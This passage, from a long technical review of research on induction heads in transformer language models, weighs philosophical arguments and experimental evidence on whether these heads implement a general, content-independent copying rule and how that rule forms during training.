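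In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner are more cautious about the classical comparison. They cite transformers that learned to bind variables in synthetic tasks, and conclude that such models can learn systematic computations over vectors with hidden compositional structure. But they leave open whether any of these models implements a classical architecture. They also report that standard transformers are almost perfect at using known words in familiar grammatical structures, but on the same kind of behavioural test they fail almost completely to produce new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Later work traced some of these failures to quirks of the benchmarks, and models improved significantly once researchers removed the quirks.

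Induction heads relate more to the first ability because they fit new tokens into a fixed pattern. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality, and even a perfect induction head wouldn't refute that.

### Must a rule be separate from its data?

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection to finding abstract rules in neural networks. They start from Gallistel and King's view that a network's internal states are holistic, meaning that the information in one part depends on many other parts. If so, an input can affect the network only as a whole, and no component can represent a rule independently of the data it applies to. They conclude that a system can represent an abstract rule only if it separates memory from processor internally. But they accept that theory alone can't rule out that training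 produces this separation. They call for experiments, and expect that settling whether transformers contain symbolic rules will also require analyzing the algorithms involved.

Their own experiments used T5, a transformer that reads one sequence and writes another. They trained it further on short tasks with letters, such as copying a sequence or detecting whether any letter occurs twice. When they trained it on ten letters and tested it on ten others, accuracy ranged from 0.88 to 1.00.

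A further experiment added a shortcut to the training data. In training for repetition detection, for example, every sequence with a repeated letter used one set of ten letters, and every sequence without a repeat used the other set. The test swapped the sets. Accuracy on the three classification tasks fell to between 0 and 0.10, which suggests that the model had mostly learned which letters went with which answer. Accuracy on copying and reversing was still 0.72 to 0.75. When 10 per cent of the training examples broke the link between letters and answers, accuracy on copying and reversing rose to 0.99 or more, but accuracy on repetition detection stayed at or below 0.30. Good results on new letters therefore don't show that a model will learn a general rule when a shortcut is available.

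Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that copying was easier because the model could attend to one input position and write one letter at a time. The input and output then serve as external memory and the transformer as the processor, so the whole system could be symbolic even if the network alone is not.

An induction circuit seems to have the required division between procedure and data. The procedure is in the weights, which stay fixed while the model reads, and the data are in the activations. If an experimenter can replace the record of A while leaving B and everything else in place, the network isn't holistic in the way the objection assumes. How cleanly this can be done in a given model has to be tested.

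Their standard for an abstract rule is also stricter than Shea's standard for content-independence. As a possible non-symbolic explanation of their results, they describe a model that detects identical tokens by comparing the corresponding numbers in the tokens' embeddings. For a token with the embedding $(0,1)$, it compares 0 with 0 and 1 with 1, and the same comparisons work for $(1,0)$. A matching matrix close to the identity does something very similar, multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. This gives 1 when either token is compared with itself and 0 when the two are compared with each other. By Shea's definition, this can be content-independent, because the comparison is the same for both tokens and is correct for the same reason.

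A model's success at a task is evidence that it follows a general rule only if it would fail without that rule. A model can treat tokens with similar embeddings alike without following any general rule, so the most useful test tokens are ones that have little in common.

### Klein's argument from format

The philosopher Colin Klein doubts that transformers represent data in the right format for human-like language processing. *What do Language Models Model?* (Klein 2025) describes a format as a way of organising data, defined partly by what stays the same when a system operates on the data. A set has no order, a list puts its items in a single order, and a tree or graph has more structure than a list. Klein thinks cognitive science has shown that human language needs more structure than a list, and he argues that transformers support lists at most.

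He relies on two mathematical properties. In a transformer whose positions can all attend to one another, shuffling the rows of the input merely shuffles the output in the same way:

$$T(PX) = P\,T(X)$$

Here $P$ moves tokens to different positions, whereas the earlier equivariance condition gave tokens new names. Such a model knows the order of the words only because its input includes information about position. In a model that attends only to earlier positions, a further property holds:

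$$T(X_{[n]}) \approx T(X)_{[n]}$$

where $X_{[n]}$ is the first $n$ positions of the text. The vectors for "When lions eat humans" are the same whether the text stops there or continues with "they get a bad".

Later words therefore can't revise the representation of earlier ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". Only the later words show whether "fish" is a verb or a noun, and by then the vector at "fish" is fixed. He concludes that the model probably can't build a syntactic tree. He concedes that later positions could in principle hold the structure, but sees no obvious way for transformers to do this. Klein archived the draft in August 2025 with a note that he was not entirely happy with it, though he stood by the general argument.

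Induction heads can be content-independent even if Klein is right, because continuing a repeated pattern requires only a list and a way to compare its items. The property that prevents "fish" from changing also prevents later tokens from changing the record of A, which helps the induction circuit.

Pointer arithmetic also suggests a way around Klein's conclusion, because it stores an earlier token's position at a later position. A tree consists of links between items, and a model could store each link at the later of the two items. The vector at "need" could record that "fish" was a verb, so the vector at "fish" would not have to change and no single position would have to hold the whole tree. Millière and Buckner's survey cites circuits for subject-verb agreement and other long-distance relations as evidence that models become sensitive to hierarchical structure. Klein could reply with his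 own distinction between representing facts about a tree and having a tree-like format. His argument therefore challenges the broader claims about compositionality more than the claim about copying.

### Which conclusions survive

Millière and Buckner's central conclusion holds for the idealised circuit under Shea's graded definition. Their comparison with classical variables is less exact, and applying some standards requires measurements on trained heads.

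| Standard | Idealised circuit | Trained head |
|---|---|---|
| Same procedure for every token | Meets it | Plausible, since tokens share $Z$, unless heads specialise |
| Right for the same reason whatever the token | Meets it for recalling what followed A; by degree for predicting what comes next | The same for exact matches; weaker for matches between similar tokens |
| Exact permutation equivariance | Meets it | Fails, by an amount that needs measuring |
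| One common cause (Davies) | Meets it | Likely within a head, uncertain across several |
| Memory separate from processing (Gallistel and King) | Meets it within one text | Depends on how cleanly the subspaces separate |
| Indirect addressing | Only with pointer arithmetic | Evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2 |
| Classical variable | Holds any token, but can't overwrite an old value | Requires swaps that work on new tokens |

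## Do trained induction heads treat all tokens alike?

An idealised induction head treats every token the same way by construction. Whether a trained head does so has to be measured, and the first measurements used random tokens.

### The random-token test

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends from each token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first copy. In copying, the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

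Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, turn the first property into a number. They take 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$, repeat them as $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$, and add up the attention that goes to the right place:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They average this over 1,000 random sequences and divide by the total attention, so a head that always attended to the right token would score 1. On a similar measure, a head that Olsson and colleagues picked from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Training text contains nothing like these sequences, so scores this high are good evidence that the head works on a very wide range of tokens.

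The scores are averages, though, so 0.75 could also come from a head that works perfectly on three-quarters of the vocabulary and not at all on the rest. Feucht and colleagues draw their random tokens by shuffling real documents, because some tokens in the vocabulary were so rare in training that the model barely learned them. This is sensible for finding induction heads, but it leaves out the tokens on which copying is most likely to fail.

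Errors on ordinary text are a different kind of evidence. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions just before and just after its induction heads formed, using the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the changes were at repeated tokens. The model became better at finishing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", so the model now predicted it again, as it would if it were copying whatever came last time.

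### Two definitions of an induction head

Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism, the pair of heads in their two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues also wanted to study models with MLPs, so they instead defined an induction head by its behaviour on the random-token test.

The blog post *Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that readers conflate the two definitions. They combine the mechanism found in the small model with the importance of induction heads in large ones, and conclude that researchers know how copying works in large models. A high score on random tokens shows that a head in layer 28 continues repeated sequences, but it doesn't show how the head does so.

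The post also questions how much the score reveals about a head's behaviour on normal text. Its author suspects that some heads do complicated processing that uses whatever structure natural text provides, and fall back on induction when random tokens give them nothing else to use. For example, a known GPT-2 circuit works out which of two people a sentence should name next, and four of its heads are in the top 10 per cent on both scores. Two of them name the person, and the other two pass information to those two through a further set of heads. If the suspicion is right, the random-token test measures heads when they treat tokens most alike, and they may be more selective on ordinary prose.

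Olsson and colleagues had already found heads with more than one behaviour in their 13-billion-parameter model. One head in layer 7 scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. When they gave the model the same sentence in English, French and German, this head attended to the earlier word with the same meaning as the upcoming word, even where the languages order their words differently. It did not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, and they guess that later layers complete the translation.

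Another head scored 0.94 and 0.69. It was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65 per cent of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same category. With four categories in random order, that figure would be about 25 per cent if category had no effect on attention.

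They offer two explanations for why one head would do both literal copying and more abstract matching. The head may run a general procedure, "find something similar and continue in the same way", which amounts to exact copying when the text repeats exactly. Or it may copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly, and match more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, where an English word and its French translation may have nearly the same vector.

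The second explanation fits content-independence better. The head would compare vectors the same way in every case, and earlier layers would supply the learned fact that "temple" and "Tempel" correspond. The circuit as a whole would still depend on that fact. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer these heads, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

### How much the simple circuit explains

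Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much the textbook mechanism explains in another two-layer model, using a method called causal scrubbing. The experimenter states which paths through the network matter for a behaviour and feeds the other paths unrelated text. If the statement is correct, the network should predict about as well as before.

Their model had two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLPs, and two induction heads. They considered only predictions that follow tokens after which copying tends to beat plain word-pair statistics. When they fed the induction heads an unrelated text, the model's loss (its average prediction error) on these predictions rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They scored each account of the circuit by the percentage of that 0.053 increase it recovered. The score can fall below zero or exceed 100 per cent.

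| What the induction heads may draw on | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit: current token for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the token two places back, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
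| Also the full output of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

Most of what the researchers had to add to the simple account, which gave a recovery of only 35 per cent, doesn't depend on which tokens are in the text. The first addition is a constant background from other heads, which the induction heads had presumably adapted to during training. The second suggests that the heads follow a rule that is more elaborate than the textbook one but just as general, in which they compare longer stretches of text, so "X A" matches an earlier "X A" better than an earlier "Y A".

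The previous-token head is a clearer exception, because it doesn't always attend to the previous token. After "a" or "an" it tends to attend two places back, and at the final piece of "I've" it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually after curly quotation marks and at the word "to". The researchers used a short list of such tokens to sort positions into typical and atypical ones. Adding this distinction to a simplified version of the full account raised the recovery from 86 to 89 per cent. The gain is small, but the identity of a token here changes what the circuit records, which would never happen in an idealised induction head.

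The researchers selected tokens after which copying is useful, so the study can't show how evenly the heads treat the whole vocabulary. When they counted all tokens, the accounts recovered less of the loss.

### Fifty thousand tokens in a narrow channel

The network's limited size is another reason to expect induction heads to handle some tokens better than others. The vector at B's position has to hold B, a record of A, and any other information the model uses there. The induction head then has to pass B through its own few dimensions. Matching can work with an imprecise record of A, since it only has to find the best candidate among the tokens in the text. Copying requires more precision because the output has to pick out B from the entire vocabulary.

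To see how hard it is for a small head to keep tokens distinct, suppose each of 50,000 tokens has a random pattern of 32 plus and minus signs, one for each of the head's dimensions. There are more than four billion such patterns, so probably no two tokens would share one. But a typical token's pattern would match that of the most similar other token in 27 or 28 of the 32 places. A head that raised the logit of the correct token, B, by 10 would then raise the most similar token's by about 7. B would still rank first, with several other tokens close behind. Trained embeddings are not random, and several heads can share the work, so real models may do better than this.

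The model could also save space by storing roughly B minus A at B's position. The head could then copy this difference to the final position, where the embedding of A would cancel the "minus A" and leave B. This too works only if the network compresses both tokens with little error.

An informal test of the argument used a two-layer attention-only model with 256 dimensions, 32 of them for each head. The texts consisted of random tokens with the pair A B among them and a second A at the end. Let $p$ be the probability of B at the end, and $p_0$ its probability after the same tokens in shuffled order, where B almost never follows A. The strength of induction is then

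$$S = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The test covered the first 10,000 tokens of the vocabulary, each in the role of A in 256 texts and in the role of B in another 256. The strength varied widely from token to token but was quite high for almost all of them, so the model had not dealt with its limited space by handling only a small set of common tokens. Copying also boosted tokens whose unembedding vectors resembled B's. Relative to random tokens, they gained about half as much as B did.

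The variation was similar whether a token had to be copied or only matched. Lack of space may therefore not be the main cause, since one would expect it to produce more variation in copying. Another possible cause is learned confidence, which would make copying weaker after "the" than after a rare name. The test didn't cover this possibility.

The token-by-token figures are the most direct evidence on this question. They support the view that there is one widely applicable procedure, which works better on some tokens than on others. However, they come from a tiny model and measure it as a whole, so they can't show whether the unevenness is in the heads or in the vocabulary tables.

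### Several possible continuations

A repeated token has often been followed by different tokens earlier in the text. In the text A B A C A, the idealised head at the final A splits its attention equally between B and C. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) examines what a group of trained induction heads does instead, in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters.

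The researchers first repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. A fourth also attended to the words around each earlier match. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each one three times, in mixed order. The versions contain the same words and differ only in word order. Most of the heads came to attend more to successors from earlier copies of the same version. One head spread its attention over all the versions for the first three phrases and then concentrated on the matching ones. Saanum and Schulz suggest an adaptive mechanism, perhaps one with a prediction-error signal. Part of the change needs no such mechanism,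 because the heads have no matching copy to attend to when a version first appears.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar heads in every model it covers. The induction heads that learned which successor was correct were in later layers, while induction heads in earlier layers showed no sign of learning. Ablating the induction heads severely reduced accuracy on sequences where the right continuation depends on more than the current token.

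Heads that tend to copy different successors are a problem for the idea of a single induction algorithm, since "copy the first successor" and "copy the latest successor" give different answers. They are less of a problem for content-independence, because choosing by recency or by the preceding words depends on how the text is arranged, and it could work the same way for any tokens. Saanum and Schulz didn't test whether it does, because all their prompts came from one phrase and its scrambled forms.

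### Copying tokens and copying meanings

A head that copies one token at a time has trouble with tasks such as translation, where a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy whole words. They studied four open models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

Their method uses the later tokens of a word such as "waxwing", which begins with "w" and "ax". The first prompt contains some random tokens, the word, the same random tokens again, and a final "w". The second prompt replaces everything before the repetition with other tokens, so that there is nothing to copy. They take each head's output at the position just before the final "w" in the first prompt and patch it into the same position in the second. A head that copies token by token should promote "w" at that position. If the patch raises the probability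 of "ax" after the final "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word.

Averaging this effect over 1,024 names and other multi-token terms gives each head a concept copying score. The token copying score uses the same procedure, but replaces the word with random tokens and measures the effect on the next token. The two scores did not correlate, and few heads ranked near the top on both. As a check, Feucht and colleagues measured how much heads promoted later tokens in random sequences. The largest effect there was at most a third of the largest effect for real words, so the concept heads seem to copy meaningful units and not just longer strings.

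The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens within a word. If "windowpane" is split into "window", "p" and "ane", a token induction head that is about to copy the word attends to "window". A concept induction head attends to the last token, "ane", where models tend to gather the meaning of the whole word. The division isn't perfect, since the head with the third-highest token copying score in Llama-2-7b also attended to word endings.

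To find out what each kind contributes, the researchers gave the models a numbered list of ten words followed by a parallel list to complete. The second list could contain English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies of those words. The ablations had clearly different effects in Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Token induction heads ablated | Concept induction heads ablated |
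|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

Either route can copy English words, so copying them still works after either ablation. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, while Pythia's results for token heads were less clear. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that token heads can help with meaning-based tasks in those cases.

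With 32 token induction heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that the intact model copied exactly. It replaced "in many cases" with "many times" and reordered the clauses. Given a short Python loop to copy, Llama-3-8b produced a one-line expression that builds the same list. Feucht and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a condition in which a reader may see "canary" and say "parrot".

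They also patched the outputs of concept heads from one translation prompt into another. In one example, the first prompt translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and the second translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. After the patch, the model gave the Chinese word for "child". These heads apparently carry a meaning that the model can express in any of several languages.

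A token induction head can copy a token that means nothing in its context, so it may be content-independent with respect to meaning. A concept induction head responds to meaning regardless of which token expressed it, and can distinguish meanings that share a token. When Feucht and colleagues used the weights of these heads to read the internal state at the end of "cardinals", they got words about sport, the Catholic Church or birds, depending on the prompt. The two-layer mechanism, and the claim that it works for any A and B, apply to token induction heads.

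A head that can copy nonsense doesn't need meaning to copy, but it may still copy some tokens better than others. Similarly, concept heads may copy well-known names better than obscure ones.

### How much in-context learning depends on these heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt tested this against an alternative explanation, function-vector heads. Given a few examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, function-vector heads produce a vector that represents the task. If an experimenter adds this vector to the model's activations in another prompt, the model tends to do the task without any examples.

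Yin and Steinhardt find function-vector heads by shuffling the answers in a prompt's examples so they no longer teach the task. They then patch in a head's average output from intact prompts and measure how much this restores the right answer. In seven of their 12 models, the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads had no overlap with the top 2 per cent of induction heads, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But function-vector heads typically had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile.

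This correlation had confounded earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without accounting for it, performance on tasks with worked examples fell more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still did serious damage. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

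The order was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the gain in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more, though the difference shrank as the models grew. The two groups were partly measuring different things. Copying predicts the many repeated names and phrases in ordinary text well, but it can't supply the opposite of a new word when that answer isn't in the examples. *Beyond Induction Heads* also makes the point that induction heads account for in-context learning only when the answer is in the context.

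Many function-vector heads start as induction heads and change later in training, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models need induction first. They trained a one-billion-parameter model in the usual way and a second one with no training signal from tokens that completed an already repeated pair. This removed 31.7 per cent of the 40 billion training tokens from the loss, but kept them in the model's input.

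The second model was 66 per cent less accurate than the first at continuing repeated random sequences. Of the tasks that require extracting an answer from the prompt, 24 showed significant differences between the models, and the second model did worse on 23 of them. Of the tasks that require producing something new, 21 showed significant differences, and the second model did better on 13. Its accuracy was 42.3 per cent on naming capitals, compared with 29.6 for the first model, but 15.8 per cent on judging sentiment, compared with 64.1. Some of the first model's successes apparently came from copying labels. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, the second model did better on 24 of 25 tasks. Strong copying therefore doesn't seem necessary for the more abstract kind of in-context learning, at least in models of this size.

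Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports a related result for heads that perform induction over abstract variables instead of tokens. Injecting function vectors into prompts with no examples raised accuracy to up to 86 per cent and largely substituted for those heads.

Plain induction can still explain behaviour that looks more sophisticated. Park and colleagues placed 16 common words on a four-by-four grid, in positions unrelated to their meanings, and gave a model a long sequence of words from a random walk between neighbours. The model learned to predict valid next steps, and the arrangement of its internal vectors for the words came to resemble the grid. They concluded that the model had reorganised its representations to fit the new structure.

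*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler account. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be next to "apple" on the grid, so copying one of those words always gives a valid step. In Llama-3.1-8B, the intact model gave valid steps a total probability of about 0.90. Ablating the four strongest induction heads reduced this to about 0.60, and ablating 32 reduced it to about 0.40. Ablating 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. The resemblance to the grid could be a by-product of previous-token heads, which mix each word's vector with that of a neighbour. Adding to each of 16 random vectors the average of its neighbours' vectors produced a visible grid after one round.

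The words' meanings don't help with this task, so it is a fair demonstration of copying that doesn't depend on meaning. However, it uses only 16 common words. The model also kept improving as the walk got longer even with 32 induction heads ablated, so other components must contribute too.

Most of this work used small or medium-sized models. Olsson and colleagues measured heads in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, but ablated heads only in the small ones. Yin and Steinhardt's models have between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They cite an ablation study by Bansal and colleagues on a 66-billion-parameter model, but that study didn't separate induction heads from function-vector heads. The token-by-token measurements come from a two-layer model. Larger models can divide the work among far more heads, with the number rising from 48 in the smallest of Yin and Steinhardt's models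 to more than 1,000 in the largest. But the heads are not much wider in larger models, with between 64 and 256 dimensions across all 12 models, so each one still has to handle the whole vocabulary with few dimensions.

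## Does the procedure work on unfamiliar symbols?

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads using random sequences that are new to a model, but every token in them is familiar. Other experiments use tokens that are unfamiliar in stronger senses. This section distinguishes three kinds of test.

The easiest test uses familiar tokens in new combinations, which the model is unlikely to have memorised. A harder test uses tokens that the model was trained on and has useful embeddings for, but never had to look up as part of a repeated pattern. The hardest test uses tokens that were absent from training, so their embeddings never acquired any meaning.

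A classical program easily passes even the untrained-token test because it stores every symbol as a string of bits and compares or copies symbols by comparing or copying their bits. These operations don't depend on whether the program has handled the symbol before, which is why Marcus could demand rules that apply to any item. In a transformer, a symbol is a vector, and what the network can do with it depends on how training changed that vector.

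### New combinations and a shared subspace

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer attention-only model on sequences of 64 tokens. Each sequence contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens twice, with filler around it. In training, some of the 64 vocabulary items were much more common than others. In the test, all the items were equally common and the repeated segment was 25 tokens long.

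At first the model learned only which tokens were common, which reduced errors on sequences like those in training but not on the test. Around step 2,000, errors on both fell abruptly as the directions the first head writes to became aligned with the directions the second head reads from. A one-layer model only ever learned token frequencies.

Song and colleagues then looked for the same alignment in pretrained language models, where many previous-token heads and induction heads work at once. When they shuffled the QK matrices among a model's induction heads, the probability of correct copying changed only slightly. When they instead substituted QK matrices from randomly chosen other heads, the probability fell sharply.

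They also estimated a single subspace from the induction heads' QK matrices, using 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the model's dimensions in other models. Restricting a quarter of all attention heads to this subspace reduced copying accuracy only slightly, while removing the subspace from the same heads eliminated most of that accuracy.

These results bear on whether each induction head serves its own group of tokens. If matching matrices can be swapped between heads, the heads must read records in roughly the same format, as expected of a general store for the preceding token. But the measurements are averages over familiar tokens, so the shared subspace could still represent some tokens poorly.

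Induction heads also matter most in tasks where stored associations are of little use. Song and colleagues replaced the names and category labels in simple language tasks with arbitrary symbols. Removing 50 induction heads hurt accuracy on these versions much more than removing 50 random heads, but made little difference on the ordinary versions. On school mathematics problems with symbols such as "$#" in place of names and objects, removing 250 induction heads reduced Llama-2-70B's accuracy from 0.87 to 0.10, while removing 250 random heads reduced it to 0.76.

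### Familiar tokens in new roles

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated text from the character statistics of Shakespeare, except that in each sequence a few "trigger" characters were always followed by a character chosen afresh for that sequence. To predict what came after a trigger, the model had to copy the character that had followed it earlier in the sequence, while the usual statistics gave the best predictions everywhere else.

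When the triggers stayed the same throughout training, a two-layer model got over 99 per cent of the copied characters right, but its second-layer head responded only to those triggers. When the triggers changed from sequence to sequence, accuracy was 95 per cent and the head responded to every repeated character.

The fixed-trigger head is a good example of what sceptics suspect induction heads are. Poor embeddings can't explain its failure to respond to other characters, because those characters were common in the training text. But training never rewarded copying after them, so ignoring them was also correct. Both heads have the same architecture and differ because of their training data.

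In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) used a stricter version of the new-role test. Their models saw one example of an ABA or ABB pattern, then two more tokens, and had to complete the second pattern in the same way. In some training sets, each token appeared only as A or only as B, and the test reversed these roles. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test, but did well when every token could appear in both roles during training. Models with larger vocabularies passed even when every token had appeared in only one role during training.

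A symbol's new role can also be a new position in a calculation. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19", with addition modulo 59, so that sums start again from 0 at 59. They withheld about 30 per cent of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 was also missing wherever c stood for 1. They also kept some of the 12 variables out of one of the two positions in the sum. The trained model scored 99.4 per cent on the withheld pairs and 99.6 per cent on variables in withheld positions.

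Its circuit is a modified induction head. The first layer stores the preceding variable at each number's position and the variables to be added at the final position. The second layer matches these variables and retrieves the corresponding numbers. An MLP then adds them. Its input is nearly the same vector whether a number came from a variable or appeared directly in the sum. Exoo and colleagues ran this last part of the network alone on all pairs of numbers, and it got 99.94 per cent right. Unlike an ordinary induction circuit, this one passes a retrieved value to a separate procedure, as a program can.

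The circuit generalizes, but only over a narrow range. Its first-layer head finds the variable partly by position and partly because numbers attend strongly to variables, so it depends on the type of token. For much of training, until about step 14,500, the model also failed completely when b was the second item in the sum, because the final position attended to b too weakly. Later training fixed this. In another run, the problem affected a different variable.

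### How the circuit forms

Bietti and colleagues use a simplified model with fixed random embeddings to explain the learning step by step. The model first learns which characters usually follow which, because that depends only on the current character.

The copying half of the induction head is learned next. Attention is still almost uniform, so the head adds up everything in the text. The correct answer B always appears in that text, while other characters are no more likely to appear there than usual. Raising the logit of whatever occurs in the text therefore helps a little, so the copying matrix improves before the head can locate B.

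Once attending to a character raises its logit, the model predicts better by attending more to B than to its neighbours. B's position already carries a weak signal of A, because the first layer averages over earlier characters, and the matching matrix can learn from this signal. The first-layer head then attends more sharply to the previous position, which strengthens the signal and makes matching easier. When Bietti and colleagues froze individual matrices for the first 300 steps, the query and key matrices learned nothing until the copying matrix had been trained.

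An induction head can appear suddenly without a sudden change in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the heads to the texts that influenced them most. It reports that these texts are spread evenly over training, and that the heads kept developing when the experimenters masked 95 per cent of the samples in the critical period. Chance plays a part in where the circuit forms. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, any of three pairs of heads could become an induction circuit, and *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that the initial size of their weights doesn't reliably predict which pair does.

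### When training favours the general rule

Gradient descent reinforces any method that reduces the error, including shortcuts. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analyse a case where a shortcut works perfectly in training. Each text has $\ell$ filler tokens, a trigger and its successor, another $\ell$ filler tokens, and the trigger again. The token to copy is always in the middle, so a model can find it by position without comparing any tokens. The shortcut fails when the two stretches of filler differ in length.

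The position to copy from changes with $\ell$, so the model needs a separate positional association for each length, and only texts of that length strengthen it. Every text strengthens the association between a trigger and what followed it. Kawata and colleagues compare the two with the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of training texts with filler length $\ell$. If all texts have the same length, $R$ is 1. If lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, it is about 0.27. For a simplified one-layer model that receives the previous token as part of its input, they prove that a low enough $R$ produces an induction head and a high one produces the shortcut. Three-layer transformers with ordinary training showed the same tendency, with a less sharp transition.

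The threshold for $R$ falls in proportion to the number of different triggers, so more triggers make the induction head harder to learn. This is compatible with the results on varied tokens, because variety helps most when it affects whatever the shortcut relies on. The shortcut that Kawata and colleagues consider ignores which token the trigger is, so more triggers don't weaken it, but they do divide the training signal for matching among more tokens. Bietti and colleagues also found that varied triggers slowed learning, although they produced the more general head.

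Other experiments vary how much there is to memorise. Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool. Models trained on pools of fewer than about 740 segments, which they could memorise, failed to learn the general rule within 20,000 steps. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also finds a critical level of diversity. Below it, training ends in memorisation, and above it the model switches abruptly to a solution with induction heads.

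Li and Webb measured the effect inside the network by replacing the model's average internal representation of one pattern with that of another and counting how often its answer changed to match. The rate was near zero with 200 training examples and 100 per cent with 100,000. When the model had two patterns to learn, the rate was 5 per cent for a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100 per cent for 500 or more. Learning ten patterns instead of two raised the rate for 100 tokens to 95 per cent. They took these measurements when a model first reached 95 per cent accuracy. Much longer training eventually raised the rate for small vocabularies too.

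The general circuit can also disappear. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that models trained too often on the same data lost much of their ability to copy and that their induction heads deteriorated. In one two-layer model, a head that used skip-trigrams (stored associations typical of one-layer models) seemed to have replaced the induction head.

### How separate associations can add up to a rule

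The matching matrix that Bietti and colleagues describe is a sum with one term for each trigger. Leaving out the transformation by the previous-token head, it is

$$S = \sum_{k \in Q} e_k e_k^\top$$

where $Q$ is the set of triggers and $e_k$ is the embedding of trigger $k$. Written this way it looks like a lookup table. But suppose the embeddings are random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. A token $u$ that was never a trigger still overlaps slightly with every trigger, so its match score with itself is

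$$e_u^\top S\, e_u = \sum_{k \in Q} (e_u \cdot e_k)^2 \approx \frac{|Q|}{d}$$

and a trained trigger scores about 1 more. With 128 dimensions and 10 triggers, the new token scores about 0.08 and a trigger about 1.07. With 1,280 triggers, the scores are about 10 and 11, while two different tokens typically score within about 1 of zero. The new token now matches itself almost as well as the trained ones do, although no term in the sum is for it.

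A matrix can therefore start as a list of associations and become a general comparison as the number of associations exceeds the available dimensions. Whether it implements "one rule" or "many entries" then depends partly on how many entries share the same space.

If the model has separate tables for embedding and unembedding, the copying matrix links each embedding $e_k$ to an unrelated output vector $o_k$. A new token's score is then a sum of terms $(o_u \cdot o_k)(e_k \cdot e_u)$, which are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel. With 1,280 trained tokens, a trained token scores about 1 and a new one about 0, give or take 0.3, so training on more tokens doesn't help here.

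### Tokens that training never touched

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, prove a similar contrast between comparing and copying. They study "template tasks", where a template such as $\alpha\alpha$ or $\alpha\beta$ has placeholders that different symbols can fill. For example, a model might learn to answer +1 to AA and BB and −1 to AB and BA. It is then tested on CC and CD, whose symbols did not appear in training.

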